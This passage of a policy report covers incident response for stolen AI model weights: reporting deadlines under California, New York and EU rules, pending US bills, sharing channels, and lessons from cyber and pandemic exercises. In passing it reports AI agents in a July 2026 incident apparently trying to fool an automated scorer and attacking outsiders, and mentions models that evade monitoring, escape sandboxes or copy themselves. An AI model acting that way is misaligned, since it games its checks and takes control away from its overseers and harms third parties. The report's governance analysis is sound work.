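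| California SB 53 | No | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | 72 hours | A state office |

Both state laws leave out what is probably the most common kind of weight theft, in which somebody takes the files and nothing visible happens for months. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and Bot Mutiny describes the same condition in New York's law. Loss of control also counts only if it injures someone. California's 24-hour rule doesn't cover these thefts either, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't meet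 that definition. Under a literal reading, a lab that watched a thief prepare an attack with its model would not have to report it to the state until the attack injured someone.

One category in SB 53 requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether the July 2026 attack would qualify. The agents were being tested on hacking, not deception. They meant to fool an automated scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as monitoring.

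The EU code is much broader. Its definition of exfiltration includes mere "access" to weights in secure storage, by the model or by an unauthorised person, and the five days can start with a reasonable suspicion that the lab's model was involved. A lawyer could argue that the code doesn't cover a harmless theft, because the AI Act's definitions take precedence over the code's, and the Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm it leads to. But the code explicitly lists exfiltrated weights, so a company that has signed it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

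Suppose a lab discovers on a Monday morning that a thief has copied a checkpoint, and nobody has been hurt. If the lab has signed the EU code, it must report the theft by Saturday morning. It does not have to report to California or New York. Six weeks later, the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The lab must now report to both states, and New York's deadline comes first. By then, state officials have missed six weeks in which they might have warned hospitals.

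New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company could therefore delay the report by delaying the determination. The playbook should name the person who makes the determination and have someone record the time.

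According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting. Publicly listed companies have separate duties to investors. Someone at the lab should keep the full list of deadlines and check it every few months.

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. Four proposals were pending in early December 2026:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
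- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the first three, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models.
- **The AI Incident Reporting Act** would give developers seven days to report, with faster reporting where serious harm is imminent or under way.

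The last of these, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), comes closest to what a response team would need. It covers attempted thefts of weights that had a credible prospect of success, and signs that a model is trying to exfiltrate weights, even if nobody is hurt. The Commerce Department could pass the reports to police and intelligence agencies. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

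The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's own development, deployment or internal use of a model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). That might end an unauthorised run inside a lab that refused to stop it, but an order to the developer would not stop a thief with a copy. The summary mentions no matching power over the thief's cloud provider.

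### Early reports that turn out to be wrong

The usual objection to short deadlines is that early reports are unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines which assume the cause has been fully analyzed will produce premature reports or put an unrealistic burden on the people writing them. The July incident gives this some support, since investigators later corrected OpenAI's first account of what its agents were trying to do, and the number of outsiders affected kept rising for months.

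Existing rules require little information in the first report. California requires only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four things, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Under the EU code, the first report can omit the root cause. A company can state which facts it doesn't yet have, but it must then provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California accepts amended reports, and the House bill would require supplements as facts emerge.

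Early reports go wrong mostly when they explain too much. Within an hour of discovery, a lab could report that someone copied at least 400 gigabytes of a named checkpoint on Tuesday, and that it doesn't know who did it or whether they have the rest. All of that may still be true a month later.

Correcting a notice later works less well when the notice makes someone act immediately. If a provider suspends the wrong customer, a correction the next day won't restore the lost day of service. A lab requesting action should therefore state what it has observed and what it only suspects, and ask first for steps that the provider can reverse.

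Reporting rules can also be too broad, which corrections don't fix. The Frontier Model Forum worries that overly broad definitions will produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. The House bill's first category covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight or circumvent safeguards, except in tests designed to provoke it. Suppose a lab ran 5,000 tests a week and found unsanctioned actions as often as the UK's AI Security Institute did in the test it halted in July. If the lab had to report every such run, it would send about 400 reports a week. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, interprets that bill as requiring a federal report within 72 hours every time a model broke out of its sandbox.

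Vague definitions cause trouble even in cyber incident reporting, a more mature field. In 2022, the US passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

It would be better to require labs to give prompt, individual notice whenever weights leave a lab, even if no one is hurt, and to let them report minor escapes in batches. Thefts of weights are rare enough that officials could read every notice. The EU code already lets a company add similar incidents to its report on the first one, if it meets the first deadline.

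### Channels that already exist

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says the first year led to concrete security improvements at member firms, though it doesn't describe any.

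The agreement would help after a theft, because a member could pass on an intruder's network addresses and methods, and three of the participants run large cloud businesses. But recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, and the entry for incident response is about strengthening plans "in advance". The published terms don't commit anyone to answer within an hour. Hugging Face, the victim in July, was not a participant. The Forum also told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, so a lab that alerts the other members still has to file its own reports.

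The main document for contact with the US government is the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025 after two exercises with industry. It lists what companies should include when they share an incident, such as how they detected it and which systems it affected, and describes what the agency may then do, including passing a version to others at risk. Senders can mark their information with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. Everything in the playbook is voluntary. CISA wrote it with attacks on AI systems in mind, so it fits a theft by outsiders better than a model that copies itself.

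State offices may receive reports that federal responders never see. California's law allows officials to forward reports to the federal government but doesn't require it. New York's office is part of the state's financial regulator, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. Until a system like this exists, a lab should assume that a report to one authority won't reach the others.

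In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had a 24-hour communication protocol and named contacts at government agencies. SB 53 has since required the largest developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but a published framework can describe a process without including contact details.

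The most notable addition between governments is a US–China channel for AI incidents, which Axios reported in September 2026 alongside a wider dialogue on AI. It is probably most useful for preventing misunderstandings. If agents from an American lab attacked a Chinese company, the Chinese government might mistake the attack for a deliberate operation, and a quick message with technical details could help show that it wasn't. The channel would help little if either government had ordered the theft. A lab can't use it directly, so it needs to know which US official can and what that official would want to see first.

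Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that governments set up such back-channels before a crisis, because formal talks among many countries move too slowly to help during one. It also proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, based in the existing network of AI safety institutes, which already test models together and have agreements with labs. These teams are its most practical suggestion for the events described here, since an expert in London who already knows one in Washington can settle in one call whether two agencies are looking at the same copy.

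### Where the parties will disagree

Police may want a stolen copy to keep running so that they can find out who is using it, while the lab and the victims want it shut down. Under the theft playbook, responders may watch a copy only for a fixed time and with a named person's approval, and the same rule can apply to outsiders. If the copy is attacking people or making more copies, the host disconnects it at once. Otherwise investigators may ask for a delay of a stated length, and the lab and the host should know beforehand which police officer is authorized to ask. The host should also test how it would preserve the contents of a large server, because ordinary snapshots often leave out accelerator memory. The weights will usually be on disk as well, but the record of what the model was doing may not be.

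Lawyers will tell responders to write down as little as possible, because a court could order the lab to hand over a frank email about its own mistakes. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give an outside firm's investigation of a data breach to customers who were suing it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would help, but it has not been enacted. Under the bill, a report would not waive legal privilege and courts could not admit it as evidence against the developer, although plaintiffs could still prove their case from other sources. In the meantime, engineers can keep a plain log of times, addresses, hashes and actions, while lawyers write their assessment of fault separately. Counsel should also approve, in advance, a short list of facts that responders may share without asking, starting with stolen credentials.

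Companies worry more about competition law in an emergency than they should. Rivals get into trouble for discussing prices, customers or release plans, not for sharing an intruder's network address. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators from US antitrust law, but Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in late 2025, so lawyers need to check that it is in force. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a warning about a lab's own misbehaving model. CNAS proposes expanding the act to include such risks and asking the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance that good-faith cooperation on alignment is acceptable. A joint decision by several labs to cut off a particular customer would be more legally sensitive than a warning, so each lab should decide for itself whether to do so.

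An intelligence agency might learn from an intercepted message that a foreign state has a lab's weights, but be unable to explain how it knows without risking the source. Agencies deal with this by writing a short unclassified version that gives the recipient instructions without the reasons. For example, an engineer could start work after being told only to check one checkpoint's access logs for the second week of May. The lab should have a few people with security clearances who can hear the rest, and since clearances can take months, it has to apply well before it needs them. At least one of those people should have the authority to stop a transfer or a training run, because they can't explain the danger to a decision-maker who lacks a clearance.

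The hardest case is a foreign provider that doesn't answer. If it belongs to an American company, US law can require the parent to hand over records it controls, even those stored abroad. Otherwise, governments can turn to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member country to staff a contact point around the clock and lets members ask one another to preserve data quickly, but China and Russia are not members. Formal requests for evidence between countries often take months, which is too slow to stop a running copy.

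The lab can contact the companies that the provider depends on, such as the owner of the data centre or the network operator that connects it to the internet. Cutting that connection would end the copy's attacks on outsiders, but the copy could keep running inside the building and the thief could move the disks. The playbook should give the provider a short deadline, perhaps two hours, and have someone else contact the upstream companies and the government while the first caller is still waiting. If the provider works for the state that stole the weights, none of these calls will succeed. The lab should then treat that copy as lost and assign staff to warn anyone the model could be used against.

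## Choosing the kind of exercise: what cybersecurity drills reveal

An exercise reveals a fault only if someone has to use the faulty thing. Managers discussing a theft around a table may notice that two of them expect to give the order to cut the connection. They won't notice that the cloud provider's emergency number is out of date unless someone dials it. A lab should therefore choose an exercise based on the faults it worries about. Cybersecurity teams have run exercises for decades, and their records give fair evidence about which kinds of exercise reveal which faults. The evidence that exercises make people better at handling real incidents is much weaker.

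### CISA's two AI tabletops

In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. CISA said more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated attack on an "AI-enabled system". Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir sent people, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*.

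Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise later that year. CISA counted about 150 specialists across the two exercises, so the second was probably larger. The first exercise gathered ideas for a playbook, and the second tested a draft of it on AI companies and on critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Testing a draft is a good use of a tabletop exercise, because confusing instructions are easy to fix before publication.

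Neither exercise looks much like a rehearsal for stolen weights. CISA's summary page, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, gives the scenario from the first exercise but not the second. Its listed goals concern sharing information about a "multistage AI incident" and don't mention weights or a model that copies itself. A lab that attended got useful practice in talking to the government but would still need to rehearse a theft separately.

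The most concrete benefit anyone reported was learning whom to contact. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the first exercise, which took only four hours, helped the agency work out whom to call at the companies and helped the companies work out whom to call in government.

In *Thoughts*, a set of personal reflections on the exercise, Lucas praised it but doubted that a lack of channels was the real obstacle to sharing. Organisations may keep quiet because they think sharing is riskier than it's worth. If Lucas is right, a tabletop will tend to miss the problem, because sharing a fictional breach carries no risk. A company lawyer has no reason to block an imaginary warning to a competitor, even if they would fight to stop a real one. Organisers can make the test more realistic by having the lawyers approve the exact wording of a warning, with the competitor's name on it.

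The word "tabletop" also covers events with different aims. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 technology executives, including one from OpenAI, to the Pentagon for half a day. U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the aim as speeding up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. Taking part in such an event doesn't show that a lab can respond to an incident.

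### Faults that keep coming back

Cyber Storm is a national functional exercise that CISA runs about every two years. Players take part from their own desks. In April 2024, more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations spent three days responding to a fictional group that had broken into badly configured cloud accounts.

Some participants found that their main way of communicating had stopped working and that they had no backup on record, according to CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). Many didn't know whom to contact and lost time finding out. A tabletop exercise could easily have missed these problems, because the people participants need to reach are usually in the same room.

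The cloud providers had staff standing by to help their customers during the exercise, but got far fewer calls than they expected. CISA explains that some players hadn't discovered the cloud part of the attack by the time the exercise ended, and that others may have coped without help. But most participants had never read their service agreements closely, and many were surprised at how little a provider can see of its customers' data. A lab that is counting on its provider to hunt for a running copy of its model could find that the provider can't see enough to do so.

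The previous edition, in March 2022, used a different scenario, involving ransomware and attacks on industrial equipment, but CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022) contains several of the same complaints.

| Fault | March 2022 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No backup communications | Participants recommended setting up a second channel | Some organisations lost their main channel and had no other |
| Unclear federal roles | The national plan did not fully divide the work between CISA and the FBI | Participants still did not understand how federal agencies would coordinate |
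| Staff unfamiliar with the plan | Organisations needed to review their plans and train people on them | Staff did not know whom to contact, and plans had gaps |
| Slow release of sensitive information | Officials took too long to declassify useful details | Officials spent too long on sensitivity labels, often for information that was already public |

The confusion over federal roles predates both reports. CISA's *Cyber Storm*, a history of the series, describes the September 2010 exercise as the main test of the roles and authorities in a new national response plan. The government has since replaced that plan, but 14 years after the exercise, people were still unsure who did what.

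Organisations do sometimes ignore earlier findings, but these repeats don't prove that they did, because the participants change. The 2024 exercise concentrated on food and agriculture and included 30 companies from that sector, some of which may have been making these mistakes for the first time. This explanation is weaker for the federal agencies, which take part every time.

During the 2022 Cyber Storm exercise, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from four allied countries wrote a joint warning with practical advice, the first in any Cyber Storm. CISA took this as a sign that the process had matured since 2020. It probably had, but the agencies had also written real warnings together in the meantime, so the exercises can't be the only reason.

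GridEx, an exercise the North American electricity industry has held every two years since 2011, has also encountered the communications problem. Its organisers have repeatedly recommended better ways for utilities to talk when normal phone and data networks fail. NATO countries have had trouble coordinating. In an exercise described by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, some participants were in Poland and others joined from their home countries, and they struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. One observer noted that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". A lab with offices in San Francisco and London could find the same problem by scheduling an exercise across a shift change.

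Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia has run since 2010, is the best-known live-fire exercise. Security Blue Team's *Locked Shield 26* describes teams defending a working computer environment against real attacks. This is a much harder test of technical skill than Cyber Storm. But the organisers publish little about individual teams' mistakes, so outsiders can't easily tell which ones recur. The teams also defend a network built for the exercise, so a lab's engineers could perform very well without discovering flaws in their own systems, such as a weight store that keeps no access logs.

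### Does practice improve the real response?

Most of the evidence that exercises work comes from people who have just finished one. CISA drew the Cyber Storm findings from observers' notes, questionnaires and debriefing meetings. In 2022 participants found the exercise produced learning "relevant to real-world incident response". They may well be right, but although participants can easily report a problem such as a missing phone number, they can't know whether they will respond any faster next time.

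Close studies of tabletop exercises tend to cover very few of them. In 2015 the Norwegian researchers Maria Bartnes Line and Nils Brede Moe published observations of the same tabletop at three electricity companies. They concluded that the team has to include technical staff, managers and business staff, that everyone has to understand the goal, and that the facilitator has to keep up some time pressure. The advice is sensible, but Line and Moe were studying what goes wrong during exercises. They inferred that the same problems would hamper a real response, and didn't observe the companies during an actual attack.

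The evidence is better for one part of an exercise, the discussion afterwards. In 2013 the psychologists Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples, with 2,136 people in all, from research on debriefs. Teams and individuals who debriefed performed about 25 per cent better on average than those who didn't. Because this is measured performance, it is stronger evidence than questionnaire answers. But the studies came from fields such as medicine and aviation, and mostly involved tasks that people repeat often, unlike responding to a weight theft.

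Security training can also do much less than its organisers hope. In a randomised experiment published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training had a failure rate only 1.7 per cent lower on average than those who didn't. This is a reason to measure whether tabletop exercises work before assuming that they do, though it isn't evidence against them, because commanding an incident is very different from deciding whether to click on a link.

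Measuring the effect of exercises on real incidents would be extremely difficult. A trial might follow 100 companies, half of which hold regular exercises. If five of the 100 suffered a serious break-in each year, each half would have only two or three incidents a year, all of them different, so researchers would have to wait a very long time for a clear answer.

### Why cheaper breaches don't settle it

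Companies that sell exercises often quote surveys of what breaches cost. In IBM's 2022 survey of 550 organisations that had suffered a breach, those with a response team and a regularly tested plan lost $2.66 million less on average than those with neither. Because the two groups differed in both respects, the figure can't show how much the testing helped.

IBM also did not choose at random which companies tested their plans. A company that tests its plan probably also has more security staff, better logs and an executive who cares about the subject. Any of these could make a breach cheaper.

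Suppose half of all companies are well run and lose $3 million in a breach, while the rest are badly run and lose $6 million. Suppose also that testing a plan has no effect on losses, but 80 per cent of the well-run companies do it and only 20 per cent of the badly run ones. Companies that test would then lose $3.6 million on average, and companies that don't would lose $5.4 million. A survey would make testing appear to save $1.8 million when it saves nothing.

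Testing probably saves some money, since a working phone list is unlikely to make a breach more expensive, but a lab shouldn't use IBM's figure in a budget request.

### Switching things off on purpose

Large technology companies also find faults by deliberately breaking their own systems. Google has run disaster recovery tests since 2006. Staff shut down real services or pretend that a whole office has been lost, and the remaining teams have to keep the company running.

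Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described some early results in a 2012 article. In the first year, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the conference call at the right time. At the next drill, more than 100 people tried to join, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. A tabletop exercise would have had trouble finding that limit, because everyone would have agreed that there was a conference line without testing it.

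Live tests are especially good at finding hidden dependencies between systems. Google's internal service Chubby almost never failed, so engineers built other services assuming it never would. The team running Chubby began taking it down deliberately in any quarter when it had been too reliable. These planned outages revealed which services depended on Chubby more than they should.

An AI lab could, for example, switch off all internal use of one model for an hour on a quiet afternoon, with engineers ready to restore it. If the on-call engineer's paging tool turns out to use that model to sort alerts, the lab would learn this before it had to cut off a model that was attacking someone.

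Facebook's outage in October 2021 showed the limits of live testing. A faulty maintenance command disconnected the network linking the company's data centres, taking Facebook and its other services offline for about six hours. For years, the company had run "storm" drills in which it took down a service, a data centre or a whole region. It said these drills helped staff restore services without a second crash, but no drill had ever taken down the entire network. The outage also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate, and they had to get into physically secured buildings to make repairs.

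This is about the closest public comparison between exercises and a real emergency, but it is a single case reported by the company involved. Facebook did well at the part of the response it had practised, but was slow at the rest. A lab that shuts down one cluster every month could likewise be slow to shut down all of them if it has never tried.

A live failure test doesn't show how responders would handle an intruder, who can notice them and move to another system. To test that, a company needs a red team, people who attack its systems as a real intruder would. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports on two such tests by CISA. The obstacles to spotting attacks included teams working in isolation, too many separate technologies and blind spots in cloud systems. A tabletop exercise can't test whether anyone would spot an attack, because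 participants are told about it at the start.

### Realistic exercises or frequent ones

West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, argue that government cyber teams should practise under realistic conditions, as the military does. Plans change once an attacker does something unexpected, and people need to have felt that pressure before. Without realistic training, they write, "leaders can’t tell how prepared their teams are." FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) similarly argues that paperwork such as a completed assessment can't establish whether defences and procedures will work together.

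West and Gologorsky are right that a certificate or a multiple-choice test is poor evidence of how someone will behave in a real incident. They suggest giving people comparable hands-on tasks over time. In their invented example, an analyst takes four hours to complete a task with 50 per cent accuracy, and 25 days later takes three hours to complete a similar one with 75 per cent accuracy. The method is good, but a real study would also need a comparison group of analysts who did no extra training, because people also learn from 25 days of ordinary work.

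However, finding the fault in their best example doesn't require a very realistic exercise. In exercises they describe, the documented procedure had left out some of the people who needed to be told or consulted. Somebody could find this omission in an afternoon by reading the procedure aloud to the people it affects and asking who is missing.

Tabletop exercises also take less staff time, so a lab can hold them more often. Suppose a tabletop takes ten people three hours, plus 20 hours of preparation, for a total of 50 hours. A functional exercise with 60 people over three eight-hour days would take 1,440 hours, not counting planning. With those hours, a lab could instead hold a tabletop every month for a year, with a different executive missing each time, and have more than half the hours left. CISA's ready-made packages would save some of the preparation.

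A lab that holds only tabletop exercises gives its people practice at discussing a response but not at carrying it out. Someone might say that cutting the connection takes five minutes, everyone agrees, and the figure goes into the playbook untested. If the cut really takes 40 minutes, about 260 more gigabytes will leave at one gigabit per second.

So labs should start with the exercises that need the least time and staff, and use them to produce a list of claims to check. Cyber Storm's organisers do something like this, holding seminars and tabletops in the months before the main event. If someone at a tabletop says an engineer can cut the connection in five minutes, the lab can time an engineer doing it the same week. A tabletop can also reveal that two managers disagree about who is in charge, without occupying 60 people for three days.

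West and Gologorsky also think that teams can train well without an exact copy of their own network. That is true for improving analysts' skills, but a lab that wants to find out whether its logs would show which checkpoint a thief opened has to test its own systems or a very faithful duplicate. A small test on the real weight store is more useful for finding faults like gaps in the logs than an elaborate exercise on someone else's network. The lab can use a dummy checkpoint, a file of random numbers as large as a real one, so that nothing valuable leaves.

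| Fault | Cheapest exercise that reliably finds it | How to run it for model weights | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear authority | Tabletop exercise | Ask who may cut the connection when the person named in the playbook is on a flight | A seminar, because nobody has to decide anything |
| Wrong phone numbers | Drill | Ring every number in the playbook on a Sunday night, including the cloud provider's | A tabletop with all the contacts in the room |
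| Slow shutdown | Timed drill on a duplicate system, then on the real one | Measure from the order until the last job ends or the last data leaves | A tabletop, because people guess the time |
| Missing logs | Drill on the real weight store | Copy out part of a dummy checkpoint, then ask staff which files left and when | Any exercise in which the organisers hand out the logs |
| Unnoticed alerts | Unannounced red-team test | Send a dummy checkpoint out slowly over several days and see whether anyone reacts | Any exercise that opens with news of an incident |
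| Hidden dependencies | Live failure test | Switch off internal use of one model for an hour | A duplicate system that lacks the same connections |

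## Making lessons stick: the record of pandemic exercises

The event that a large exercise simulates seldom happens soon afterwards, so it is hard to tell whether the exercise helped. Pandemics are the main exception. The UK held a national exercise in 2016, the United States held one in August 2019, and South Korea held a much smaller one in December 2019, all before Covid-19 reached them. The British and American exercises revealed serious weaknesses that remained when the virus arrived. They also left out some of the first decisions their governments would have to make.

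### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from the UK's governments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in the three-day Exercise Cygnus. The scenario was an influenza pandemic in its seventh week, affecting up to half the population and causing 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

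The official report on Cygnus concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons. For instance, hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which had no capacity for a surge.

Hallett (2024), in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the first report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, found that 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020. The government had therefore carried out eight in more than three and a half years. The follow-up had started promptly, then lost momentum:

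| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A committee chaired by the prime minister discussed pandemic flu and asked for work on more radical ways to limit transmission. Nobody mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus |
| March 2017 | Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board |
| April 2017 | The board's work plan left out the more radical measures |
| August 2017 | A senior official warned that the health department had not committed enough resources |
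| Early 2018 | The original deadline for all the work passed |
| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board did not meet |
| 23 January 2020 | The board met again, about a week before the UK announced its first Covid-19 cases |

Planning for a "no deal" exit from the European Union took many of the staff, as several witnesses told the Inquiry. But the warning about resources came in August 2017 and the first deadline passed in early 2018, before the sharp growth in no-deal planning that officials described in late 2018. Hallett concluded that the work would have been late anyway. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, argued that no-deal planning had made the government "match fit" for Covid-19, because it had recruited about 15,000 people who could move to other work. The extra staff were surely useful, but there was no mass testing system for them to run.

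The board may have made the problem harder to see. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry he had been reassured that a structure existed to deal with the findings, but four months after he took office the board stopped meeting for a year.

Some of the follow-up did help. Officials had finished a draft law for an influenza pandemic, which the government adapted into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Parliament passed the act in days, which would have been much harder if lawyers had had to write it from scratch.

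### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise was larger. Over four days in August 2019, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations responded to a new strain of bird flu that tourists had carried out of China. The scenario forecast 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the US. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) sets out what the Department of Health and Human Services, which ran the exercise, thought had gone wrong:

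- **Authority.** HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but had no way to give other departments tasks.
- **Money.** It would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic strain appeared, and it didn't have it.
- **Supplies.** The country couldn't make enough masks, syringes, drugs or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same imports.
- **Information.** HHS and the federal disaster agency, FEMA, used different information systems and each sent its own briefings to the White House.

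Most of this came true within months. President Trump signed an $8.3 billion emergency funding bill on 6 March 2020, 46 days after the first confirmed US case, and hospitals ran short of masks that spring.

HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. The White House replied that it had issued an executive order to improve flu vaccines, a reasonable step against influenza that didn't help against a coronavirus. But the administration had only about five months before the first US case in January 2020, the same month the final report is dated, and nobody could have built a domestic mask industry in that time. Crimson Contagion is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus, because the UK had more than three years to act after that exercise.

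The failure to settle who was in charge is harder to excuse. HHS says it created the exercise series because the 2009 flu pandemic, Ebola and Zika had already shown that the country needed to prepare better for emergencies in which FEMA doesn't lead the response. The government could have adopted a written rule on who would lead, at almost no cost, well before 2019.

### The decisions nobody practised

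Even if governments had carried out every recommendation, large gaps would have remained because of what the scenarios assumed. In Crimson Contagion, existing antiviral drugs worked against the virus, and the government had stockpiled a vaccine that was partly effective as a first dose. Participants could therefore discuss who should get the vaccine first. When Covid-19 arrived, there was no vaccine or proven drug, so governments had to decide how far to restrict people's lives to slow its spread.

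According to Hallett, no exercise in any of the UK's four nations before Covid-19 had tested a lockdown, compulsory social distancing, mass contact tracing or mass testing. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons when the pandemic struck, many more than the UK government, but like the UK government it had no contact tracing system that could grow to the size needed. Completing the lessons was unlikely to produce such a system, because Cygnus had not tested whether anyone could stop the virus from spreading.

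Planning for influenza was sensible. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the biggest predictable disease risk. Planners did more damage by assuming that a pandemic would spread whatever the government did, which led them to prepare to cope with the sick and the dead. Officials in South Korea and Taiwan believed they could halt an outbreak with the right infrastructure, and had built some of it.

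Both exercises also began well into the outbreak. Crimson Contagion started 47 days after the first American case, a point the real pandemic reached on 7 March 2020. By then the US had lost much of February to a faulty test from its disease control agency. Government Technology describes exercise documents from Connecticut in which officials know the virus is in the state but not how many people have it, because there has been too little testing. So the organisers had foreseen the problem, but they made it part of the background, and participants encountered it too late to prevent it.

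Exercise Alice, another British exercise, had come much closer. Held in February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, it simulated an outbreak of MERS, a dangerous coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed quarantine and asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. Nor did anyone there consider the two exercises together and ask how the UK would stop a new disease that was as dangerous as MERS and spread as widely as the one in Cygnus.

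The usual way of evaluating an exercise would have missed this. HHS's evaluators compared what participants did with existing plans, policies and procedures. That works well for finding people who don't follow the plan and places where the plan is unclear, but it is much less likely to reveal that the plan is for the wrong emergency. Hallett recommends having outside experts challenge the design of an exercise before it is held. That seems the right stage, since participants can't do much about a scenario once it has started.

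### South Korea's unknown pneumonia

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean infectious disease specialists worked through a tabletop exercise in which a family caught an unidentified pneumonia on a trip to China and it spread to their colleagues and to medical staff. The specialists developed a procedure for identifying the virus and its origin, along with testing techniques. South Korea's first suspected Covid-19 patient appeared 34 days later, on 20 January.

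A Reuters story in The Japan Times (2020) reported that the exercise "led directly" to tools South Korea used against the real virus. Choi and Cho write in *There Were Still Heroes* that by 31 January the country had introduced a six-hour test, while earlier tests had taken about two days.

The evidence that the exercise caused that improvement is thin, since it comes from one expert who was involved and an unpublished government document. The laboratory team behind the exercise had existed since 2018. It had already sorted unknown diseases into five groups by their symptoms, designed testing procedures for them, and begun preparing an exercise about a new coronavirus in September of that year. The exercise probably refined work that was well under way.

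South Korea might have done nearly as well without the December exercise, because it had other advantages. After MERS it changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it built up a network of public and private laboratories. Chinese scientists also published the virus's genetic sequence in January, which let laboratories everywhere start designing tests.

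Even so, the Korean exercise is useful to compare with Exercise Alice. Both dealt with a coronavirus and drew on the 2015 MERS outbreak. The Korean specialists worked on a procedure that their own laboratories would use, whereas the British participants wrote recommendations for a department that didn't hand them out. One comparison can't prove that this explains the different outcomes, but it is a good reason to include the people who will make a repair and have them start on it during the exercise.

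### What researchers measure

In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the published studies of health emergency exercises. In most of the studies, researchers asked participants soon after the exercise what they had learned and how confident they felt, and the answers were generally positive. Few researchers checked whether the organisation later fixed the problems identified, or whether anyone did better in a real emergency. Cygnus could have counted as a success by the measures most studies used, since people learned a lot from it and its main conclusion was correct.

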